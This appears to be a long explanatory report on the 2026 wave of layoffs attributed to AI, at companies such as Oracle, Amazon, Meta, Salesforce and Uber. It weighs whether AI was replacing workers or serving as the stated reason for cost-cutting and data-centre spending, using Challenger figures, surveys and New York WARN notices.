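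Xbox is the only clear case of weak business among the six companies' large cuts. Meta's first-quarter revenue rose 33% from a year earlier. The value of Oracle's signed contracts for future work rose from $138 billion to $638 billion in a year. In October 2025 Galetti wrote that Amazon was "performing well". Some smaller cuts also came at companies that were doing well. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Cisco, which makes networking equipment, planned 4,000 cuts while raising its revenue expectations because of orders from companies that build large data centres. Falling demand therefore explains little of the total, unless one counts the slower sales growth that followed the pandemic boom, when companies like Amazon had hired for faster growth.

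### The cuts in India

Cognizant is based in the US, but more than 250,000 of its roughly 350,000 employees work in India. Dayanand reported that the company was cutting up to 15,000 jobs, about 4% of its staff, under Project Leap, and that the largest share would probably be in India. If the cuts were proportional to where its employees work, about 10,700 of the 15,000 would be there. The stated aim was to make service delivery leaner with help from AI. The 15,000 figure comes from TradingPlatforms' data, and this report has no published company statement to support it, unlike the figures for Amazon, Microsoft and Block.

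Cognizant's budget for the plan makes the figure of 15,000 job cuts believable. The company budgeted $230 million to $320 million, or roughly $15,000 to $21,000 per job if all 15,000 go. Oracle's workforce shrank by 21,000 jobs, and it spent about $88,000 for each. Pay is much lower in India than in the US, so Cognizant's lower cost per job would make sense if most of its cuts were there.

The reported 12,000 Oracle layoffs in India have less support. The American Bazaar, a news site for Indian Americans, gave that number in April alongside an estimate of up to 30,000 worldwide. Oracle has confirmed neither. Its filings list 104,000 employees outside the US in May 2025 and 92,000 a year later, a fall of 12,000. India could account for that whole fall only if Oracle's total staff in the other countries outside the US stayed level. That could have happened if Oracle was hiring elsewhere, but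 12,000 looks high. If the India estimate was too high by the same proportion as the worldwide one, the real number would be closer to 8,400, though this is a rough guess because it compares layoffs with a net fall in staff.

Oracle's US workforce shrank by about 16%, compared with 12% abroad. So although India may have had the most layoffs outside the US, the company was not simply shifting its cuts offshore.

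### Cuts outside tech

Duarte includes several employers that no tech tracker would cover. Acrisure, an American insurance broker, cut 11% of its workforce in May, or about 2,250 people, after eliminating 400 accounting roles in October 2025. Its chief executive, Greg Williams, said the company had been investing heavily in AI since 2020 and had to "push the pace" as others did the same. Like Galetti's October message, his explanation was partly about keeping up with competitors.

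The law firm Baker McKenzie cut about 600 business services jobs in February, less than 10% of its business services staff. A spokesperson named AI as one part of a review of how the firm worked, along with greater efficiency and investment in other roles. The cuts did not target lawyers.

In May, the British bank Standard Chartered was planning to cut nearly 8,000 support roles over four years, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026). Most of those jobs might still exist at the end of 2026.

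Duarte also names HSBC and UPS, but the large UPS cuts were in 2025.

At Acrisure, Baker McKenzie and Standard Chartered, the jobs were largely in accounting, administration and other support work, while the largest fall at Oracle was in research and development. If AI is taking over tasks at all of these companies, it is affecting very different kinds of job.

### Companies with several reasons

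The table sorts the reasons the six companies gave. A dash means the reason did not appear in the statements and reports described above.

| Company | Cuts in 2026 | Who gave the number | AI does the work | Money for AI | Fewer layers | Weak business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 25,754 | TradingPlatforms | One reason among several | In press reports | – | – |
| Amazon | About 16,000 | Amazon | – | "Biggest bets", in October 2025 | Main reason | – |
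| Cognizant | Up to 15,000 | TradingPlatforms | AI-supported delivery | – | – | – |
| Meta | About 10,400 | TradingPlatforms; Meta confirmed 8,000 | – | Main reason | Also given | – |
| Microsoft | About 4,800 | Microsoft | Denied | – | – | Main reason at Xbox |
| Block | Over 4,000 | Block | Main reason | – | – | – |

Meta gave several compatible reasons for its restructuring. In April, Gale wrote about offsetting the company's investments. On 18 May, two days before the layoffs, she told staff that the new structure would be "flatter", with smaller teams, and that 7,000 people would move into AI-related groups, Bloomberg reported. On the day of the layoffs, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote to staff about the race to lead in AI.

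Of the six companies, only Block said plainly that AI let a much smaller team do the work, and it accounts for about 5% of their combined cuts. Adding Cognizant, on the generous assumption that AI-supported delivery means the same thing, raises the share to 25%. Adding all of Oracle's cuts, because of one sentence in its filing, raises it to 59%. Most of the disagreement about how many of these jobs were lost to AI therefore depends on how one interprets Cognizant and Oracle, which said little about it.

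### SAP's reported plan

The German software company SAP was the largest new case at the end of the year. The 10,000 cuts that Sandle mentioned on 28 November were only a possible plan.

The year's earlier reports suggest some caution about its size. Unconfirmed reports put Microsoft's cuts at 5,500, but the company announced 4,800. Reuters' sources gave a figure of 20% for Meta in March, twice the size of the May round. The highest estimate for Oracle was 30,000, but its workforce fell by 21,000. Three cases are not many, and reports tend to get more accurate as the date approaches. Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Cut 10% of Global Staff in May, Reuters Reports* (2026) shows that Reuters had the right number for Meta's May layoffs on 17 April, six days before Gale's memo. The same Reuters report said that Meta planned more cuts in the second half of the year. Zuckerberg told staff in May that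 he did not expect more company-wide layoffs in 2026, which would still allow smaller rounds.

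## The view that AI is taking over the work

Other executives besides Jack Dorsey of Block have said that AI lets fewer people do the same work. When Cloudflare cut a fifth of its workforce in May 2026, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, described AI and agents as "core parts of our workforce", according to Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026). Agents are AI systems that use other software to carry out a task in several steps. The same week, Brian Armstrong of Coinbase told employees that he wanted to try "one-person teams", in which a single employee manages AI agents. Andy Jassy of Amazon predicted in June 2025 that AI would shrink the company's corporate workforce, but Fortune (2026) reported that he later blamed culture and management layers for the first cuts.

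Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, said in 2025 that AI had taken over the work of several hundred human resources employees. IBM's total workforce still grew, and the company said it had moved resources into engineering, sales and marketing.

Some researchers also think AI is already eliminating jobs. Reuters' *Global Companies Cutting Jobs to Invest in AI* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists estimated AI caused 5,000 to 10,000 net job losses a month in the most exposed US industries in 2025. That would be 60,000 to 120,000 over the year. The research firm Forrester has predicted that AI could halve the customer service workforce by 2030, CX Today reported.

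The view is most convincing for companies that were growing, because a company with falling sales would need fewer people even without AI. Block and Cisco both cut jobs while their sales were rising, so either AI had made the remaining staff more productive, or these companies had employed more people than they needed. The timing also fits. Dorsey said AI models became much more capable in December 2025, and by March 2026 AI was the reason US employers gave most often for job cuts.

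### How AI reduces the number of workers a company needs

Most jobs consist of many tasks, and AI usually takes over only some of them. Each worker can then get more done, so the company needs fewer people unless demand rises as fast as output per worker.

Suppose a support team of 100 people answers 10,000 customer requests, or tickets, a week. That is 100 tickets per person. The number of people the company needs is:

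staff = tickets × (1 − share that AI resolves) ÷ tickets per person

If a team of 100 employees handles 10,000 tickets and AI starts resolving 40% of them, 60 employees can answer the remaining 6,000, provided demand stays constant. Counting the tickets AI resolves, the smaller team handles 167 tickets per employee instead of 100, a rise of 67%.

If demand rises by half, to 15,000 tickets, AI resolves 6,000 of them and leaves 9,000 for people, so the company needs a team of 90. It cuts 10 jobs, but without AI it would have had to hire 50 people. A layoff tracker would count 10 jobs lost, although the team is 60 people smaller than it would have been. To keep all 100 people busy, demand would have to rise by 67%, the same as the increase in output per worker.

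This probably overstates the saving, because AI tends to resolve the easy tickets. If the remaining ones take 25% longer than the old average, each person can answer only 80 a week. The company then needs 75 people at constant demand and about 113 if demand rises by half, so the team could grow even while AI resolves 40% of its tickets.

Demand may also rise because AI makes the work cheaper. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said the company had failed to call back more than 100 million potential customers over 26 years because it didn't have enough staff, according to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* (2025). He expected AI agents to follow up on all new potential customers, more than 10,000 a week. Some of those calls should lead to sales that people have to close.

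A company that needs fewer people doesn't have to lay anyone off. If 15% of a 100-person support team quit each year and the company replaced none of them, the team would shrink to about 61 people in three years.

### Salesforce's support team

Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff said on a podcast in 2025 that he had cut the company's support team from 9,000 people to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". AI agents and people had each handled about 1.5 million customer conversations over the same period, and customer satisfaction was about the same for both.

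If AI handles half the conversations and demand is constant, Salesforce's team of 9,000 should shrink to 4,500. The actual figure of 5,000 is close, and a modest rise in demand or harder questions could explain the difference. But Salesforce may count conversations that pass from AI to a person as handled by both, in which case AI took over less than half of the work.

Salesforce's support team shrank by 44%, but its support costs fell by less. Benioff said they had fallen by 17% since the start of 2025, according to *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs* (Shein, 2025). The cost of running the AI may have offset part of the savings, or some of the staff reduction may have come before 2025.

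It is also unclear how many of the 4,000 people were laid off. Salesforce later wrote that the team had shrunk through attrition and redeployment, and that hundreds of employees had moved to growing parts of the business. If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, more than 3,000 people, a third of the team, must have quit or retired without being replaced. That is a lot, though possible in customer support, where many people leave every year. Founder Reports nevertheless lists all 4,000 as job losses. Either way, the reduction happened by September 2025, so it should not be part of the 176,000.

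Salesforce said in September 2025 that it no longer needed to refill support engineering posts (VCPost, *Salesforce Workforce Shrinks as Marc Benioff Credits AI for Handling Support Calls*, 2025). It gave the same explanation alongside its February 2026 cuts.

Salesforce launched Agentforce, the product behind these numbers, in 2024. About a year after the company put it on its help site, Agentforce was resolving 63% of customer questions, with roughly the same satisfaction scores as human staff. Salesforce sells Agentforce, so it has an incentive to present it well. But the figure seems to date from around the end of 2025, and AI models have improved a lot since, so agents could probably resolve more by late 2026.

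Earlier AI systems could lower the quality of customer service, as the Swedish payments company Klarna found. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025, with customer satisfaction falling, Klarna began hiring people again. Siemiatkowski admitted that the company "went too far" and that quality had suffered. If Salesforce's satisfaction scores are right, its AI agents had overcome that problem about a year later, at least for questions about its own software.

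### Freight quotes and Uber's customer operations

C.H. Robinson, an American freight broker, says its AI agents can give a customer a price quote in 30 seconds, a task that used to take an employee 15 minutes. Agents also process orders, classify freight and book pickups. The company's workforce fell from about 17,400 in 2022 to 11,855 at the end of 2025, according to Founder Reports.

The quotes are 30 times as fast, but the effect on staffing depends on how much time employees spent on them. If they spent a fifth of their time on quotes, automating all of them would cut the need for staff by 20% at most. Headcount began falling in 2022, before agents like these existed, so AI cannot have caused the early part of the decline. It probably caused some of the rest, given how many routine steps the agents now handle.

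Uber is a weaker example of AI replacing workers than the headlines suggest. TradingPlatforms counted 560 job cuts at the company in July 2026, which Compare the Cloud described as explicitly tied to automating customer operations. Uber said only that it had cut 10% of its community operations team, which handles customer support. Bloomberg's *Uber cuts 10% of customer service jobs to ‘embrace’ AI* (2026) reports that Uber does not disclose the team's size. If 560 is right, the team had about 5,600 people, a sixth of Uber's 34,000 employees.

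That is possible, but TradingPlatforms' other number for Uber looks wrong. It counted 340 cuts earlier in the year, exactly 1% of 34,000. Bloomberg reported that June cuts in Uber's human resources division affected *less than* 1% of staff. The tracker seems to have used the upper limit as the count, and the 560 may be a similar estimate.

Uber also did not say AI was already doing the work. Megha Yethadka, who runs community operations, told her staff that the division had made "some strides" in using AI but had become too complex. "We cannot scale frontier technology on top of fragmented processes", she wrote. By her account, Uber cut the jobs to simplify the division so it could automate more later. Peter Cappelli, a professor at the Wharton business school, argues that some companies only hope AI will cover the work of people they have let go, according to IBTimes UK's *Uber Cut 23% of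 Its HR Staff* (2026).

Uber announced its biggest cut of the year in September and gave a different explanation. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Uber is cutting 3,300 jobs despite double-digit growth* that the company planned to eliminate 3,300 jobs, about six times the July number, and that its chief executive said the savings would go towards growth.

### What US employers tell Challenger

Most of the numbers people cite for this view come from Challenger, Gray and Christmas. Every month the firm adds up the job cuts US employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. AI first appeared among the reasons in 2023. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges and summarises economic reports for traders, advises caution with the figures because they don't separate cuts due soon from those planned for later.

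Employers cited AI for 54,836 job cuts in 2025, about 5% of the total. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for May put the number for the first five months of 2026 at 87,714, or 22% of all announced cuts. In May, employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts, which was 40% of that month's total and the most in any month since the firm began tracking AI as a reason for cuts.

AI-attributed cuts then fell sharply to 1,265 in October before rising to 20,992 in November, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), which covers the latest report, published on 3 December. That brought the total for the year to 142,393. The table shows the monthly figures for 2026. Those for January and for July to September come from subtracting the other months from the running totals.

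| Period in 2026 | Cuts for which employers cited AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,624 | 7% |
| February | 4,680 | 10% |
| March | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 31% |
| July to September | 18,393 | 14% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

By the end of September, shortly after Madhyamam reported 176,000 job cuts worldwide, Challenger had linked about 120,000 US cuts to AI. A worldwide total of 176,000 cuts attributed to AI was therefore plausible, but the US figure doesn't establish which cuts Madhyamam's total included.

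Total job cuts fell even as those attributed to AI rose. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counted 692,510 announced US job cuts from January to November, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Much of the drop came from government, which had made huge cuts in 2025, but cuts outside government still fell by about 23%. So AI has not led US employers to announce more job cuts overall. It could still have prevented a larger fall, or employers may be citing AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

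### A stated reason is not a measured cause

The main objection to using these numbers as evidence is that Challenger records what employers say, and nobody checks it. To measure how many jobs AI replaced, a researcher would need to know how much of each team's work AI had taken over and how many people the company would have kept without it. Employers seldom publish either. Salesforce came unusually close to publishing both, but its numbers cover only one team, and the company was advertising its AI product.

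The monthly totals also vary too much to reflect changes in what AI can do. Employers had cited AI for 54,694 cuts by the end of November 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) for that month, which leaves only 142 for December. The monthly total was 38,579 in May 2026 and had fallen to 1,265 by October, although AI did not get worse over the summer. AI may be replacing people at a steadier rate while companies announce the cuts in large batches, but in that case no single month, including May, is a good measure of the pace.

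Procter & Gamble may account for most of November's jump. The household-goods maker announced that month that it would cut between 20% and 30% of the jobs in its product-supply division by 2030, and gave AI as one reason. It is based in Ohio, where announced cuts rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later. If Procter & Gamble was responsible for nearly all of that increase, and Challenger attributed its whole plan to AI, the plan made up about two thirds of the month's AI-attributed cuts. Few of those jobs would have ended yet, and the company is presumably relying partly on automation it has not built.

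Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, thought the change in who was citing AI mattered more. He pointed out that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing it and linking it to long-term plans for how they work. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record, and Allstate was among those that mentioned AI. This is some evidence that the explanation has spread beyond companies that sell AI or spend heavily on it. But it may have spread because other employers copied it, rather than because AI was doing more of the work.

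The count can also be too low. It leaves out most jobs that disappear when a company doesn't replace people who quit, which is how Salesforce says its support team shrank. Goldman's estimate for 2025 was higher than Challenger's 54,836, even though Goldman covered only the most exposed industries and subtracted new jobs. Both numbers are uncertain, but we would expect this gap if AI reduced hiring more than it caused layoffs.

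A survey by the research firm Gartner offers a rough test of whether AI was doing the work at companies that cut staff. Gartner surveyed 350 executives at large companies that were trying out or using AI agents and other automation. About 80% reported workforce reductions, but Founder Reports says Gartner found no correlation between those reductions and better returns on the investment. If AI had generally taken over the work of the people who left, the companies that cut staff should have had better returns. The test is weak because some companies were still running pilots and the AI itself costs money.

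Andy Challenger made a more cautious claim in April, when AI was already the most common reason for job cuts in his firm's reports. He said that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing the money for those roles, according to CME Group (2026).

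## The view that cost-cutting is the cause and AI the stated reason

Tech employers cut 167,000 jobs in the first three months of 2023, according to an Investor's Business Daily article posted under IEEE ComSoc's *Big Tech AI spending binge results in massive job cuts!* That is nearly as many as the 176,000 in the Indian reports, in a third of the time. AI could have had little to do with those cuts, because ChatGPT had been public for only a few months. Companies can dismiss people on this scale without software to take over their work, so a high total in 2026 is not by itself evidence that AI is replacing workers.

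On the cost-cutting view, companies cut jobs in 2026 because they had too many staff, profits that disappointed investors, or data centers to pay for, and they cited AI as the reason because it made the cuts sound like progress. Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Financial Times that he had seen no compelling evidence that these firms were automating a lot of work. He thinks many of the announcements were attempts to impress investors. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, doesn't find the big layoff announcements credible either, although she thinks AI is helping companies get by with less hiring.

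### Hiring in 2020 to 2022

Demand for online services jumped during the pandemic, and tech companies hired as if it would keep growing at that rate. CompTIA, a trade group for the IT industry, estimates that US tech employment rose from 8.7 million in 2020 to 9.6 million in 2023 and was still 9.6 million in 2025. Meta's headcount nearly doubled between 2019 and the end of 2022, to 86,482. IEEE ComSoc reported that Snap still had 65% more staff in spring 2026 than before the pandemic, even though Snap kept making operating losses.

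Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, said on a podcast that many companies were overstaffed by as much as 50% to 75%, and that AI gave them "the silver bullet excuse". A company that needs 100 people and employs 150 to 175 could dismiss 33% to 43% of its staff without AI. Block's 40% cut falls inside that range. But Andreessen's estimate is a remark on a podcast, and it would take a lot of evidence to show that a company employed 50% more people than it needed. Enrico Moretti, an economist at Berkeley, made a milder version of the argument in PYMNTS's *Tech Titans Slash 140K Jobs as AI Spending Soars* (2026), saying that tech executives typically credit AI with efficiency gains rather than admit that they hired too many people.

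Meta's headcount fits this argument less well than one might expect. Layoffs in 2023 reduced it by 22%, to about 67,500. Meta then hired again and had 78,865 employees at the end of 2025. Without the people it laid off in May 2026, it had about 67,500, almost the same as after the 2023 cuts. So Meta had already removed much of its pandemic surplus in 2023, and the 2026 cuts reversed the growth that came afterwards. It may still have been overstaffed in 2023, since 67,500 is roughly 50% more than it employed in 2019. But its sales have also grown a lot since 2019, and it presumably thought it needed the 11,000 people it added after the 2023 layoffs.

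Seth Robinson of CompTIA puts more weight on interest rates. He told Investor's Business Daily that tech hiring had been soft since 2023, when few companies were able to use AI tools, and that the timing fits the Federal Reserve's rate increases much better. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and profits that are years away less valuable today, so companies drop speculative projects and the people working on them. This explains the 2023 hiring slowdown well, but it is a weaker explanation for early 2026, when something else must have changed, because Layoffs.fyi counted 81,747 tech layoffs in three months, the most since the start of 2023.

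### Pressure on profits

Analysts' questions about efficiency on company earnings calls tripled in two years, according to IEEE ComSoc. Analysts watch revenue per employee, among other measures. A company that dismisses 10% of its staff and keeps the same sales raises this number by 11%, whether or not the remaining staff get more done. Oracle's revenue per employee was well below Microsoft's, so Oracle had a reason to cut jobs even if AI had not changed how its staff worked.

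PayPal is a fairly clear case of a company with a savings target. According to Founder Reports, it planned to cut about 4,760 jobs over two to three years, and its finance chief told analysts in May that simpler operations and more use of AI would help save $1.5 billion. AI is one way to reach that target, so some of the savings may depend on whether it works.

Share prices had also fallen sharply in 2026 at many of the software companies that made cuts, as investors worried about what AI would do to their businesses. In that sense, AI contributed to the layoffs by threatening sales. This explanation fits the largest companies less well. Meta and Block were both growing, so any pressure on them came from investors' expectations rather than falling revenue.

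### Paying for data centers

Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets, which for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta now means mostly data centers and AI chips. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) put their planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, a total of as much as $740 billion. Tom's Hardware reported that the four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025.

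Mark Zuckerberg has described the trade-off openly. After announcing the May layoffs, he told Meta's staff that the company had two main costs, people and computing infrastructure, and that investing more in one left less for the other. The obvious way to test this is to see how much of the computing bill the layoffs could cover. Assume that each job costs Meta $300,000 a year in pay, benefits and other expenses:

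10,000 jobs × $300,000 = $3 billion a year

$3 billion ÷ $145 billion ≈ 2%

The $300,000 is an assumption, but other figures suggest it isn't far off. Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, also estimated that Meta's cuts could save $3 billion a year, or $375,000 for each of the 8,000 people laid off in May. Snap expected to save more than $500 million a year from about 1,000 layoffs and 300 closed vacancies, or roughly $385,000 per post. Even at $400,000 per job, 10,000 cuts would cover less than 3% of Meta's planned spending. Dismissing everyone Meta employed at the end of 2025 would save about $24 billion at $300,000 each, a sixth of that spending.

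The table repeats the calculation with each company's cuts in 2026.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Job cuts, 2026 | Yearly saving at $300,000 a job | Saving as share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | About 16,000 | $4.8 billion | 2.2% |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | Not among the largest | – | – |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | About 4,800 | $1.4 billion | 0.8% |
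| Meta | Up to $145 billion | About 10,400 | $3.1 billion | 2.2% |

So the layoffs did not pay for the data centers in any literal sense. A more modest version of the argument survives, because these companies have been spending nearly all the cash they bring in. Free cash flow is what remains after a company has paid its running costs and its capital spending. Amazon's was $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, down from $25.9 billion a year earlier. In late April Wall Street expected Meta's to fall from $44 billion in 2025 to $2.3 billion in 2026, and by October The Next Web was reporting that it had turned negative. A saving of $3 billion is tiny next to $145 billion, but it is larger than everything Meta was expecting to have left over. (In 2026 itself the saving would be smaller, since the layoffs came in May and Meta had to pay severance.)

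Accounting rules also make the saving look bigger. A company spreads the price of a data center over the years it uses it, rather than subtracting it all from profit in the year it pays. If Meta spread $145 billion over six years, it would subtract about $24 billion a year, and $3 billion of saved payroll would offset 12% of that. The percentage shrinks as each new year of spending adds another annual charge. Still, an executive worried about next year's profit has more reason to cut staff than if the saving offset only 2%, its share of the full $145 billion.

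Meta did not lower its forecast for total expenses in 2026 after announcing the layoffs, which disappointed some analysts. Mahaney had expected this and thought Meta would reinvest the savings. The decision not to lower the forecast is consistent with Zuckerberg's statement that Meta was moving money from salaries to computing.

Alphabet planned to spend more than Microsoft or Meta, and The Next Web reported that its free cash flow had also turned negative, yet it isn't among the companies with the largest cuts. If data center costs forced companies to lay people off, Alphabet should have had to make large cuts too. More likely, these costs make layoffs more attractive to executives, who still decide whether to make them.

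The argument that job cuts fund AI spending is stronger at smaller companies that don't build data centers. When the software maker Atlassian eliminated 1,600 roles in March, it said the savings would "self-fund" more spending on AI, The Irish Times reported. If each role cost $300,000 a year, the cuts would free $480 million annually. That could plausibly cover a large part of what a company of Atlassian's size spends on AI, since it can rent computing power instead of building data centers. Meta gets most of the attention, but the claim that salaries are paying for AI is probably more accurate at Atlassian.

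### AI as a bill and AI as a worker

Layoffs.fyi, Andy Challenger's firm and TradingPlatforms all count cuts made to pay for AI together with cuts where AI does the work. In his firm's June report, Challenger described tech companies as "automating roles, and reallocating budgets toward new capabilities". Founder Reports points out that most coverage leaves out the budget reallocation. Meta made up more than a tenth of the AI-linked cuts in TradingPlatforms' count in July.

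One way to tell job cuts that fund AI from cuts in which AI takes over the work is to imagine that the company cancelled its AI spending the next day. If it had cut jobs to free up money, it could afford to rehire the people and would have work for them. If AI had taken over their tasks, those tasks would go undone. The two kinds of cuts also differ in whether the work continues. Customers still get answers when AI replaces a support team, but Meta did less metaverse work after it cut staff from that division in January to redirect money to AI devices.

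A company that openly cuts jobs to pay for AI isn't AI washing, because it gives its real reason. In her memo about offsetting Meta's investments, Janelle Gale never claimed that AI was doing the work of the 8,000 employees being cut. Layoff trackers and headlines were mostly responsible for grouping Meta's cuts with those at companies that did make that claim.

The two kinds of job cut can also overlap over time, because the money goes into systems that may later do the work. A former Oracle strategist, whom the Financial Times called Lindsay, said the company had pressed staff to use AI and was using them to train something that would ultimately replace them. She was in a legal dispute with Oracle, which did not comment. Even if she is right about Oracle's intentions, the company could have dismissed her to save money and automated her work later.

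Whether the jobs come back depends partly on whether AI or cost-cutting was the cause. Gartner predicted in the spring that about half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire for those roles within a year. AI models have improved quickly since then, so that estimate may well prove too high.

### What hiring managers and executives admit

The most widely quoted evidence of AI washing comes from Resume.org's *The Great Turnover* (2026), a résumé website's press release about an online survey of 1,000 US hiring managers in December 2025. In the survey, 59% said their company played up the role of AI when it froze hiring or laid people off, because that "plays better with stakeholders" than admitting that money was tight.

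Describing the respondents as "companies" is a stretch, because they were individual managers who knew about hiring decisions, and few of them would have written their company's public statements. The 59% combines the 17% who said the description fitted their company exactly with the 42% who said it fitted somewhat. A manager whose company had mentioned AI alongside three other reasons could have answered "somewhat". And because the question included hiring freezes, some of the 59% may work for companies that never laid anyone off.

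In the same survey, about 44% of managers named AI as a driver of layoffs, but only 9% said it had fully replaced any roles. Another 45% said it had partly reduced the need for new hires, and 45% saw little or no effect. Asked for the main reason for layoffs, 17% chose AI or automation and 17% chose reorganisation, according to Human Resources Director's *AI and reorganisation to fuel redundancies in 2026*. The rest, about 65%, chose financial or economic reasons, such as budget constraints, interest rates and pressure to control costs.

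This is reasonable support for the view that money was the reason for most of the layoffs these managers expected. But it dates from December 2025, when AI models improved a great deal according to Jack Dorsey, and a résumé website benefits from surveys that get press coverage. Resume.org asked nearly 1,000 business leaders a similar question two months later. According to Founder Reports, 51% said their company would lay people off in 2026 because AI was consolidating or eliminating roles. Either opinions changed quickly, or the answers depend heavily on who is asked and how the question is worded. If managers exaggerate AI's role to outsiders, they may also exaggerate it to pollsters.

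In a working paper that the National Bureau of Economic Research published in February, executives in the US and Europe expected AI to reduce headcount by 0.7% over three years. Block cut 40% of its staff that same month. The average executive runs a very different company from Block, and expectations have probably risen since, but 0.7% is far below what the year's announcements would suggest.

Some of the people who sell AI agree that companies exaggerate its role in job cuts. Babak Hodjat, the chief AI officer of Cognizant, told Nikkei Asia that "AI becomes the scapegoat" when a company hired too many people or wants to resize, according to Tom's Hardware. He was not sure that the cuts were related to real productivity gains, which he expected to take another six months to a year. He also said Cognizant did not expect to lay off staff, but by July TradingPlatforms was listing up to 15,000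 cuts there. That doesn't make him wrong about other companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, that AI was also displacing some workers, and that he didn't know the proportions.

### How investors reacted

If executives cite AI to please investors, it often doesn't work. The Financial Times looked at AI-related layoff announcements over the previous year and found that fewer than half were followed by a rise in the share price the next day. Over the 30 trading days (about six weeks) after an announcement, companies that cited AI did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq, a stock index that includes many tech companies. Among the exceptions, Block's shares rose by more than 20% right after it announced its cuts, and Cisco's also rose significantly.

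The next-day result is close to chance, since a typical share rises on about half of all days. The six-week result is large, but it doesn't show that the announcements caused the fall. Many of these companies were software makers whose shares were already dropping, and a company in trouble is more likely to cut jobs. Comparing them with similar companies that cut jobs without mentioning AI would be a much better test of how citing AI affects share prices than comparing them with the whole Nasdaq.

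Investors also had reasons specific to each company to react badly. Analysts at RBC Capital took Pinterest's January cuts as a warning of weak revenue, and the shares fell sharply. Meta's shares slipped on the day it announced its 2026 layoffs, whereas its big cuts in 2022 and 2023 had helped set off a rally. Investors could expect the earlier savings to become profit, but in 2026 they expected Meta to spend the money it saved.

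The share prices therefore suggest that citing AI doesn't reliably raise a company's stock, but executives may still try it. They saw investors reward Block in February, and it takes a while to learn that most companies don't get the same response. Anna Tavis, who teaches human capital management at New York University, thinks imitation explains a lot of the cutting. She says companies cut "because the others are doing it" and want to look aggressive about AI.

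### Reasons to understate AI's role

A good reply is that many companies have reasons to understate AI's role. In 2024, after announcing the largest layoffs in its history, UPS said that new technology had helped make them possible. Its chief executive, Carol Tomé, explained that machine learning let salespeople put together proposals without asking pricing experts. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers. Fortune (2024) called this an "AI two-step", in which a company shows investors that AI saves labour and then avoids saying that it eliminates jobs.

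Blaming layoffs on AI has probably become riskier for a company's reputation since then. Sarah Rodehorst, whose company sells software for managing layoffs, said that blaming AI explicitly carries "real reputational risk" (Onwards HR, *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI*, 2025). Companies also have less to gain from it if investors don't reward them for mentioning AI, as the share prices suggest.

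CPA Practice Advisor's *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role* (2026) covered a survey by Resume Genius, another résumé company, of 1,000 Americans laid off in the previous two years. Of those surveyed, 22% said their employer had confirmed that AI contributed, and another 31% suspected it. The suspicions are weak evidence, because laid-off workers seldom know why the company picked their jobs. The 22% is slightly above the share of US job cuts that Challenger linked to AI in 2026 and more than four times the share for 2025, so some employers may be franker with staff than with the public. It's also possible that people who believed AI played a role in their layoff were more willing to take the survey.

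### What official layoff notices show

New York is the best place to check this view, because since March 2025 the state has asked about automation in the WARN notices that employers file before large layoffs. An employer ticks a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and names the technology. In nearly a year, 162 employers filed more than 750 notices covering almost 28,300 workers, and none of the employers listed AI, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*

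HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reported that Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were among the employers that left the box empty, although all three had discussed adopting AI tools. The reasons employers gave included economic conditions, lost contracts, bankruptcy, relocation and the sale of the business.

If New York had matched Challenger's national share for 2025, about 5%, notices citing AI would have covered around 1,400 of the 28,300 workers. The actual number was zero, which is surprisingly low. A few big employers account for most AI-attributed cuts, so one state could have none of them by chance, and most of the year in question came before March 2026, when AI became the most common reason in Challenger's reports. But at least some employers seem more willing to mention AI to reporters and investors than to a labour department.

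The form may be part of the problem. The National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) explains that the state added the question without changing the law, so employers may think it is optional. Employers also have no definition of automation, and may not know whether the box covers layoffs that AI contributed to or only those it caused alone. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, said in Giella (2026), *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

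Companies sometimes cite AI in legal documents, as Oracle did in its annual report. Cloudflare told the US securities regulator that its cuts would speed its move to an "agentic AI-first operating model". Both documents are for investors, who may welcome that explanation. GitLab, a software company that cut about 350 jobs in June, used neutral language about its operating structure in its filing, while its chief executive gave the AI explanation in public comments. A company that is more careful in its filing than in its public comments may be unsure that it could defend the stronger claim.

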